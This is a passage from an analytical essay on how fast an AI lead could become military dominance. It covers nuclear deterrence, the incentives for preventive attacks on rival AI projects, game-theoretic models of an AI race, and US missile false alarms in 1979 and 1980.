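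A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls far short of AI doing the research alone. His statement and the October finding could therefore both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more research effort to stay on trend, and AI could be supplying much of that effort without speeding up progress beyond that trend.

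The growth period in the subtraction had therefore probably not started by the end of November 2026, at least at Google, but it could start fairly soon. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by the middle of 2028, complete research projects that take people months.

### From better software to usable power

At the end of the growth period, the leader has extraordinary software running in data centres. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that this would not automatically give the leader geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply its AI to particular tasks, and the AI would have to perform them at a lower cost than the alternatives. The paper warns that turning AI into geopolitical power could prove unworkable in some cases.

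If an AI system designed a much better submarine detector, a factory would still have to make it, which might require new materials and suppliers. The navy would then have to test it at sea, fit it to ships or aircraft and train crews to use it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who say that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

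MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical work to slow progress, but only to a limited extent. With abundant AI labour, a state could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could replace some experiments with simulations and later automate others with robots. These methods would shorten the time needed to turn research into working technology, perhaps greatly. They would help less with something like a submarine detector, which has to work in real oceans against real submarines.

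Cyber operations are the main exception, because the leader could deploy a new attack as soon as its AI had written it. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But the follower's defences are also software, so a follower with reasonably good AI can find and repair weaknesses at similar speed.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear arsenal

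The leader could try to neutralize the follower's nuclear weapons by any of Nikita Lalwani's three routes: destroying the arsenal, cutting its communications or intercepting whatever the follower launched. AI could help with all three, but each has its own delays.

Destroying the arsenal would require finding submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. *AI and International Security* (2026), published on the defence news site SLDinfo, describes a scenario where AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have technology otherwise expected at the end of the century, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. That is alarmingly soon for a fleet meant to serve for decades, but even at that pace it is about fourteen years away.

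Cutting communications looks faster because a cyberattack could do it. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS essay on deterrence, points out that a country can thoroughly "air-gap" its nuclear command systems, or keep them physically separate from outside networks. An attacker would then need a spy, a corrupted component or some other physical way in. Missile defence is slower still, since the leader would have to build interceptors, and the follower would probably notice them.

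Delaney also considers a more speculative method, in which swarms of tiny drones set off small explosions to jam missile launchers. He thinks the attack probably wouldn't succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. If a country had 600 warheads, an attack that disabled 95 per cent of them would still leave 30, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities. This is why Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy focus so heavily on whether any of the arsenal would survive.

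The follower would also respond. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A follower worried about its submarines could, for example, send more of them to sea or put more warheads on mobile launchers. But these steps help only if the follower can complete them before the leader is ready. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no country has been able to do for decades.

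A plausible working assumption is that a leader with vastly superhuman AI would need two to five years to be ready for a disarming strike. This allows for much faster research than today's but still leaves time for building and deployment. This conversion would then take longer than growth in most fast-takeoff scenarios and would account for most of the time the follower has.

However, a superintelligence might find a route nobody has foreseen. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses such "wonder weapons", including a fully disarming cyberattack or a way to reveal the location of every nuclear weapon. It accepts that, almost by definition, nobody can predict what one would look like. A list of known obstacles therefore can't prove that conversion would take years. The fastest routes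 would probably use equipment the leader already had, since it would then have nothing to build.

This reply is strong but hard to weigh, because someone could make it about any defence. Before relying on a new weapon, the leader would still have to be confident that it would work against the whole arsenal at the first attempt, and a full test would start the war. Simulations might provide some of that confidence, but the leader could lose cities if they were wrong. Perry World House adds that even a state with a dramatic military advantage would face the usual difficulties of using force to get the political result it wants.

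Conversion could therefore take years by any route people can now describe, but a route nobody can yet describe might take only weeks. A follower would have to plan without knowing which timescale it faced.

### Three years and six months

Suppose that growth takes twelve months and conversion another twenty-four, the bottom of the range for a disarming strike. The follower has 36 months before the leader can use its advantage:

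*36 − 5 = 31 months*

Now suppose that growth takes four months and that the leader finds a shortcut, perhaps a cyberattack, that takes only two more to prepare:

*6 − 5 = 1 month*

For both AI and missiles, the useful comparison is between the time available and the time needed. The six months in the fast AI case is about 8,800 times as long as a half-hour missile flight, but governments also take far longer to respond to a foreign research programme than a launch crew takes to turn its keys. The table compares both AI cases with the two missile examples worked out earlier, in which the time needed covers everything except the president's own decision.

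| Case | Time available | Time needed | Time left | Available ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, with radar confirmation | 30 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 1.5 |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.2 |
| AI takeoff and conversion over three years | 36 months | 5 months | 31 months | 7.2 |
| AI takeoff and conversion over six months | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 1.2 |

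By this measure, the six-month case is about as tight as an attack from a nearby submarine and tighter than an ordinary ICBM attack. The three-year case is much looser than either. The comparison with launch on warning therefore depends heavily on conversion, the term with the least evidence.

An error in the estimated time to notice also matters much more in the fast case. If the follower takes one month longer than expected to notice, it has no slack left in the fast case but still has thirty months in the slow one. If it was already watching closely when growth began and needed no time to notice, its slack in the fast case would rise from one month to three.

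The five-month figure assumes a response that takes only a month to carry out, such as a cyberattack or an urgent diplomatic offer. A follower that wanted to protect its nuclear forces by building new mobile launchers might need three years. With the four months for noticing and judging, the total would be 40 months, four more than it has even in the slow case. Winter-Levy's "windows of vulnerability" are periods like this, when a government can have plenty of time to decide on a response but too little to complete it.

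### Too fast to notice, too slow to dominate

The leader also faces a time limit, because its rival is improving too. In Delaney's example, where the United States leads and China follows, a takeoff that is too fast may catch China off guard, but if it is too slow, China will keep up and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still take China by surprise, though he would not expect that after years of fairly steady progress.

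The two worked cases show how narrow the middle might be. Suppose the follower is three months behind and grows at the same speed. In the slow case, the leader reaches vastly superhuman AI in month 12 and the follower in month 15. At that point the leader still has 21 months of conversion left, and the follower can spend all of them using equally good AI to strengthen its defences. In the fast case, the leader finishes growth in month 4 and conversion in month 6. The follower doesn't have comparable AI until month 7, too late to strengthen its defences before the leader finishes conversion.

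The leader's advantage is therefore most likely to disappear by itself in the case where the follower has ample time. A follower that expected this might sensibly do nothing except work on its own AI. Delaney lists such confidence among the reasons China might not attack, and notes that China could also steal the leader's models. In the fast case the danger is real, but the follower has only a month to recognise it and choose a response.

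Two things could widen the middle. The follower may have fewer advanced chips, as China does in Delaney's account, and might then stay behind even with a stolen copy of the leader's best model. Its growth would take longer, so the leader might complete conversion before the follower caught up. The leader could also use its early superiority to slow the follower down, for instance by repeatedly sabotaging its data centres through cyberattacks, which would give the leader time to develop slower weapons without competition.

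If that last possibility held, the follower would have to act before the leader could stop it from catching up, which might be long before the leader could disarm anyone. If the leader became able to stop it at the end of growth, the follower's deadline in the slow case would move from month 36 to month 12, and its slack would fall from 31 months to seven.

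## Use it or lose it: when waiting costs the ability to act

A closing decision window puts pressure on a government only if the government would lose something valuable by waiting. A president facing a missile attack could lose the country's silo-based missiles. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to act now because waiting may destroy the ability to act at all. Its strength depends on what the country would still have after waiting. A government that fell behind in AI would lose something different, and more slowly, so the case for acting early needs different reasons.

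### Forces that would not survive

The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a country can deter an attack only if it could still strike back after suffering one. Many politicians and strategists in the 1950s assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter argued that a large force an enemy could destroy on the ground would be useful only for striking first.

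The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, it would still be madness for them to attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach Russia. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack at about one in a million.

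Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A bomber with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would have about a one in three chance of clearing them all. The attacker could study each hurdle in advance and attack when the defender was weakest.

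Wohlstetter thought that the obvious remedy, getting the bombers into the air before the attack landed, would not be enough by itself, because the Soviet Union was gaining the ability to attack with almost no warning. The average American bomber spent about 4 per cent of its time flying, sometimes without bombs or a full load of fuel, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat.

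Quick reaction could also frighten the other side. The Hudson Institute quotes Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, warning that the easiest way to put unintended strain on an enemy is to have a force that looks "trigger-happy". Kahn wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that it might strike if it believed it was pre-empting an American strike.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how such fears might build on each other. Suppose one country doubts its bombers would survive an attack. Its rival knows this and worries that the country will strike first to avoid losing them. The country then has to worry about what its rival might do in response to that fear. Schelling called the growth in the probability of war a "multiplier" effect and tried to establish whether it could take hold between two rational players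 who both understood what was happening.

To illustrate the multiplier, suppose that each country has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and that each percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds half a point to that chance. The original 5 per cent adds 2.5 points, which add another 1.25, and so on until each country's chance reaches 10 per cent. If each point of fear added 0.8 of a point instead, the chance would reach 25 per cent. A country whose forces would survive an attack has little reason to react to the other's fear, so the increases soon become negligible.

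Adding weapons can therefore make a country less safe. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960), then a RAND economist, considered a proposal to place intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, so the American missiles would do little to deter a well-planned attack. But they could do enormous damage if the United States fired first, so Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting and might also think an American attack more likely. Ellsberg recommended submarines and well-protected or mobile missiles instead.

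### How sure a president should be

Ellsberg also worked out how likely an enemy attack would have to be before a country preferred to strike first. He called this probability the "critical risk":

*critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of being struck first)*

If a country would do much better by striking first than by being struck, its critical risk is low. Ellsberg pointed out that a Soviet attack might then look rational even in response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system sometimes generates. If being struck first were no worse than striking first, the critical risk would be 100 per cent, and the country would prefer to wait even if it were certain of an attack.

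Ellsberg was analysing a first strike, but the same reasoning applies to launch on warning. Let *p* be the probability that the reported attack is real, *C* the cost of launching on a false alarm and *V* the value of the forces that a launch would save if the attack was real. Launching has an expected benefit of *pV* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile only if:

*p > C ÷ (C + V)*

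*V* is the benefit of launching immediately instead of waiting, if the attack is real. *C* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If both are 99 on an arbitrary scale, the president should launch if the attack is more likely than not to be real. If *C* is still 99 but *V* is 1, the president should launch only if at least 99 per cent sure that the attack is real.

The two results differ because of submarines. Suppose the silo missiles matter only because they guarantee retaliation, which is worth 99. If the country has no submarines, launching the missiles saves the whole 99. If it has submarines that are 90 per cent likely to survive and receive their orders, the missiles are needed only in the other 10 per cent of cases, so *V* falls to 9.9.

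| Chance that submarines can retaliate | Value of saving the silo missiles (*V*) | Certainty needed to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 50% |
| 50% | 49.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 99% | about 1 | 99% |

The table probably overstates the effect for a country that has other uses for its silo missiles, such as damage limitation in the Cold War. For that purpose, *V* would stay well above 1 even if every submarine survived. But as William Odom pointed out, many of the American missiles would have landed on empty silos, which lowers *V*.

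A more difficult objection is that the formula covers the president's decision after the warning has arrived, when deterrence may already have failed. Supporters of launch on warning mostly wanted to prevent the attack. A government might therefore want its enemy to think that it would launch at 50 per cent certainty while privately intending to wait for 99. The Reagan directive tried to do roughly this. The danger, as Kahn described, is that an enemy that believes the bluff also has to worry about a mistaken launch.

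No threshold removes both kinds of error. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, stricter rules against one usually weaken protection against the other. Survivable forces help because they make a missed attack less damaging, so a president can set very strict rules against false alarms.

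### What a country loses by falling behind

A country that is behind in an AI race would not lose its missiles in half an hour, but three other losses might put pressure on a government to attack. These losses affect different countries at different times.

In an AI race, the most immediate thing a follower can lose by waiting is the chance to stop the leader's project. The project may be open to sabotage while it still depends on ordinary data centres, power supplies and staff. Later, the leader could use its more advanced AI to defend the project or cripple the follower's means of attack. This closing window underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to be tempted to act before the window closes.

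In Wohlstetter's terms, MAIM therefore depends on a strike-first capability. A country could lose some of its means of sabotage even before its rival has superintelligence. If it has secret access to the rival's computer systems, for example, the rival may discover and close that access at any time.

The follower could also lose its nuclear deterrent if the leader's AI made submarines easy to find or missile defences reliable. That might take years, and the deterrent might survive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents differing views on whether it would. The follower's reason to act early would be to stop the AI project while it could still deter the leader from retaliating with nuclear weapons. It would gain little by firing its own nuclear weapons before they became useless, because the leader could still retaliate.

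But a weakened deterrent would make an ordinary missile warning much more dangerous. If the chance that the submarines could retaliate fell from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, the follower's government would need to be only 67 per cent sure that an attack was real before launching, down from 99 per cent. It might set a low threshold even if it merely believed its submarines were vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI could therefore create use-it-or-lose-it pressure in the original nuclear sense, even if nobody ever attacked a data centre.

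If the leader has developed AGI and its rival has not, the leader also has something to lose, and it might attack to keep its monopoly. The United States was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb and some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. The United States did not attack, and its monopoly ended.

All of these would usually be preventive attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls such an attack "preemptive", but defines it as one made before the rival has superintelligence, which makes it preventive in the usual sense. An attack would be pre-emptive if the follower had good evidence that the leader was about to use its AI for a disarming strike, or if the leader struck because it saw the follower preparing to bomb its data centres.

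This changes what *p* means. After a missile warning, *p* is the probability that missiles are in flight. In an AI race, the follower must estimate how likely the leader's project is to produce a decisive advantage, and then how likely the leader is to use that advantage against the follower. If it puts these chances at 50 per cent and 40 per cent, *p* is their product, 20 per cent. Better intelligence about data centres could improve the first estimate, but the second depends partly on decisions that the leader's government has not yet made, and perhaps on who is in power when it makes them.

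### A promise that cannot bind

The leader could try to remove the danger by promising not to misuse its advantage. It might offer to share the economic benefits and leave the follower's government alone. Even if the offer were sincere and attractive, the follower might refuse it because the leader could break the promise once it was strong enough. James Fearon called this a commitment problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

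Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and a war today would probably leave each with half. Each would also lose 15 in the fighting, ending up with 35. Both would do better under a peaceful agreement that gave the future leader 60 and the follower 40. But if the leader expects to be strong enough next year to demand 90, the follower can expect only 10, and will do better by fighting now for 35 unless something prevents the leader from changing the terms.

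The problem in this example is that no court or stronger state can enforce the agreement, so more talks would not necessarily help. The problem exists even though neither country has misjudged its own strength or wants a war for its own sake. The leader's monopoly creates the same problem in reverse. A follower about to catch up could promise not to use its AI aggressively, but the leader could not hold it to the promise.

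Nuclear weapons change the result because both countries would lose more in a war. If each lost 45 by fighting instead of 15, the follower would get 5 from a war and 10 from accepting its decline. It would do better to accept the new terms than to fight over them, even though it would have good reason to complain. This is probably the most important argument against expecting a preventive war between the United States and China.

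Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might eventually help states make promises they couldn't break. This could make cooperation easier, but it could also make threats more effective. The technology would not help much if it arrived at the same time as the advantage the follower feared. The follower would also have to trust a commitment device that its rival had probably designed.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst and critic of MAIM, proposes a more modest promise in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for this to solve the problem by itself. Either country could make the promise today and change its mind when it saw the other pulling ahead.

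### When it pays to wait

A follower that fears being overtaken still has a reason to delay an attack, since it may find out that the threat was never real. Let *K* be the loss from attacking, including the risk of a wider war, and *L* the loss if the threat is real and nobody stops it. An attack now has a chance *s*₀ of stopping the rival, and a later one has a smaller chance *s*₁. Suppose waiting reveals whether the threat is real, and the follower attacks later only if it is.

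If the follower attacks now, it pays *K* whatever the truth turns out to be. It also suffers *L* if the threat is real and the attack fails:

*expected cost of attacking now = K + p(1 − s₀)L*

If it waits, it pays for an attack only if the threat is real, but that attack is more likely to fail:

*expected cost of waiting = p[K + (1 − s₁)L]*

Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

*(1 − p)K > p(s₀ − s₁)L*

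The left side is the expected benefit of not attacking a harmless project. The right side is the expected loss from missing the better opportunity. The rule is only an illustration, but under it, someone who recommends an early attack has to say what would be lost by waiting.

Suppose a threat is doubtful and develops slowly. Attacking costs 30, and losing to the rival costs 100. The follower thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real, and its chance of stopping the rival will fall from 60 to 40 per cent if it waits. Waiting saves 0.8 × 30, or 24, and loses 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, or 4, so the follower should wait.

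Now suppose the follower is 80 per cent sure the threat is real, expects its chance of success to fall from 60 to 10 per cent if it waits, and can attack at a cost of only 10. Waiting saves 0.2 × 10, or 2, but loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, so the follower should attack now. The table compares these choices with never attacking.

| Expected cost to the follower | Doubtful, slow threat | Likely, fast threat |
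|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 38 | 42 |
| Wait, and attack if the threat is real | 18 | 80 |
| Never attack | 20 | 80 |

In the slow case, waiting is barely better than ruling out an attack completely. In the fast case, the follower would have so little chance of success with a late attack that it would be no better than accepting defeat. The government would then face real use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because only an early attack would be useful.

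The two cases differ in several ways, and the follower's confidence in the threat matters more than speed. If only the chance of success after waiting changed in the slow case, falling to 10 per cent, the follower should still hold back, because attacking now would bring a loss of 38 and never attacking a loss of 20. But if only its confidence in the threat changed, rising from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, attacking now would bring the smallest loss. A government can therefore persuade itself to attack even if its rival's project has not changed.

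The rule for waiting can also be turned into a threshold:

*p = K ÷ [K + (s₀ − s₁)L]*

This has the same form as the rule for launching on warning, except that the loss from a missed opportunity replaces the value of the saved missiles. The threshold is 60 per cent in the slow case and about 17 per cent in the fast one. As long as a late attack would still be worthwhile, the follower should attack now only above the threshold.

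Survivable nuclear forces help a follower much as they help a president. If its submarines could still protect it from conquest, losing the AI race would be less damaging. Suppose this reduced *L* in the fast case from 100 to 20. A late attack would no longer be worth making, so the follower would have to choose between attacking now and accepting the loss. Attacking now would make sense only if the follower was more than 83 per cent sure of the threat. The measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for riding out the transition to AGI could also reduce the damage from losing.

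However, the rule assumes that waiting produces a clear answer. If another three months of intelligence reports would leave the follower as uncertain as before, it would gain nothing from the delay. The rule also leaves out the most obvious alternative to attacking, which is to build better AI. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that under standard investment theory, high uncertainty about a technology is a reason to delay, yet the United States and China are accelerating. He models this as a "preemption game", a race in which each player tries to invest before the other. The fear of losing an opportunity can make the race more dangerous even if nobody attacks.

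### Whether governments would attack

Most of the disagreement over AI and preventive war is about which numbers to use in this rule. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, so they expect an attacker to lose little and have a good chance of success. They also think the loss from doing nothing could be enormous. The sabotage threatened under MAIM ranges from covert interference to physical attacks.

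Mazarr and two RAND colleagues disagreed, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also thought a country might escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacked. If so, MAIM would give both countries another reason to hurry. Each would watch the other's AI development so suspiciously that they could end up with "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

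That is Schelling's multiplier applied to data centres. If the leader fears sabotage, it may work faster and share less information. The follower then has less time and worse evidence, which gives it more reason to attack early. MAIM's supporters can reply that the fear already exists, and that an explicit threat at least tells the leader what to avoid. The threat would work only if both governments agreed on what counted as a bid for dominance, and if sabotage remained effective long enough for the leader to back down.

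A covert operation would probably have milder consequences than bombing hundreds of targets, since it might cause no casualties and the leader might not know whom to blame. But it might only delay the leader's project. If the leader could repair the damage in a month, even flawless sabotage would have a low *s*₀ as a way of preventing defeat. The follower could repeat the operation, but each repetition would give the leader a better chance of identifying the follower and strengthening its own defences.

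Mazarr also doubts that the follower would lose much by waiting at any particular moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. Suppose that the follower's chance of success falls by only two percentage points in a month, from 60 to 58. If we score the harm from an attack at 10 and the harm from a loss at 100, the follower would have to be about 83 per cent sure of the threat to attack this month instead of waiting for the next. It could face the same choice every month, and each time it would seem sensible to wait.

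This is reassuring about sudden attacks but less so about the final outcome. A government that always waited another month could eventually lose the ability to act without facing a clear deadline. If it noticed the pattern, it might set an arbitrary deadline. Gradual progress could still protect a follower that kept up, because the size of the gap matters more than who reaches a particular level first, as IAPS points out.

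Katzke and Futerman are more worried. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, which are that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, they argue, China and Russia would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves.

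Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival but that the rival would let it happen. It is weaker as a forecast, because governments may not share its assumptions. They accept that an attack could provoke nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But they think a government might still attack if it expected to keep the war limited, for example by using conventional weapons or cyberattacks. Having these options could make an attack more likely, because a government might believe it could start a war safely.

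The risk of escalation is hard to express as a single number, but it can dominate the calculation. If an attack carried a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,000, that would add 100 to *K*. In the fast case, *K* would rise from 10 to 110, more than the entire loss the attack was meant to prevent, so the follower should not attack even if it was certain of the threat. But if its government regarded subjugation as being as bad as nuclear war and set *L* at 1,000 too, attacking would be worthwhile if it was more than about 18 per cent certain of the threat.

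It is uncertain how governments would make that comparison. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Few governments have had to choose between the two. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that the United States would accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid an unfavourable change in the balance of power.

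They nonetheless give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without direct experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, and neither seems likely to go to war over what looks like harmless computer research. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also become more dangerous if the two countries already feared each other's AI.

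In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that data centres can become military targets. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and neither host country had nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a war to destroy a rival's AI project.

The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They examined three scenarios for preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

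A state with a monopoly would have some advantages over a follower trying to prevent one. It would already have seen what AGI could do, so it would be less likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. It might also be able to use its AI to plan the attack and defend against retaliation, which would raise *s*₀ and lower *K*. But the leader would have less to fear than a follower facing permanent defeat, and it could respond to a rival that was catching up by improving its own AI further. The finding is therefore plausible, but it is based on analyzing scenarios, because no state has yet had such a monopoly.

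Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the four variables in the RAND analysis in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*: the expected shift in power, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much they would cost, and how inevitable the government thinks conflict with its rival is. These correspond fairly closely to the terms in the waiting rule. A large, rapid and lasting shift increases what the government would lose from defeat and from delay, while a belief that conflict is inevitable increases *p*.

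RAND's analysts conclude that the danger of an attack is greatest if governments expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads through the economy and armed forces more slowly, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on what governments believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

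### Prisoners or partners

In a game-theoretic paper for RAND, Philip Root is pessimistic that the two countries could avoid the problem by agreeing not to race. In his basic Prisoner's Dilemma, they end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse.

The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. Two companies that expect to do business for years have a reason to keep their promises, because each wants to keep the other's trust. In an AI race, however, one country might gain such a large advantage that it no longer needed the other's cooperation. If it expects to be beyond punishment by next year, a threat to punish cheating then is not very effective.

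Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma" rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two differ in how a country ranks the outcomes. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a race between them is worth 1, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing while the other holds back might be worth 4, so each country should race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma it might be worth only 2, so each country would prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would do the same.

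Katzke and Futerman think winning is worth less than it appears because the winner could lose control of its AI or its political system could collapse into dictatorship. Root's final model adds shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals, which Root finds could create conditions for cooperation. The two papers disagree less than their names for the game suggest, since both imply that cooperation becomes more attractive if governments think winning is dangerous too.

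But a trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, and one of them is a race. If each country thinks the other will probably race, racing is its best choice, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. With the values above, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. To raise that confidence, Katzke and Futerman propose verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

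Beliefs had a similar influence in a RAND exercise about how the US government should respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage also thought they had the least time. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, including some of the usual checks on a decision. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people may take more risks in an exercise than they would in office.

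This puts anyone advising a government about AI in what Clark calls a trap. If officials do not take advanced AI seriously, they may fail to prepare for it. Rendall and colleagues worry that the same complacency would also make them underestimate the danger of losing control of it. But if advisers convince officials that superintelligence is close and that the winner will dominate the world, officials may become more willing to attack a rival's project, or more afraid that the rival will attack theirs.

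## False alarms of nuclear attack and how they were caught

The rule for launching on warning depends on *p*, the probability that a reported attack is real. To estimate *p*, a president's advisers need to know how often the warning system is wrong. The best public evidence comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when a series of false alarms led Congress to investigate. The government later declassified many of the internal records.

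### How common alarms were

Officers dealt with most alarms on conference calls. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, ran missile warning from a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It shared its data with the Pentagon's war room, a backup war room in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC). When a sensor detected a possible missile, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" to compare their data. If there seemed to be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a "missile attack conference", included the president.

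In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported how often each kind of false alert had occurred.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

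Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. They held some because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket's exhaust to a warning satellite, and others when they moved or reconfigured a sensor. These figures exclude false data produced inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no records of those failures before June 1980, but thought they happened two or three times a year.

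Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, and faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit and reported a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported the launch "with high confidence". He found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise. The possible paths of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference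 Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

Shortly before 11 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive posting. The same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon, where officers called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off, but neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard that plane.

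In a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some of the sensor data directly, noticed the discrepancy within a minute. The conference assessing the warning rejected it less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody called a missile attack conference.

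Nobody told Carter at the time, either. He wrote on Brown's memorandum that the incident "should have been reported to me immediately", according to *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that he could not tell from Brown's explanation what had happened.

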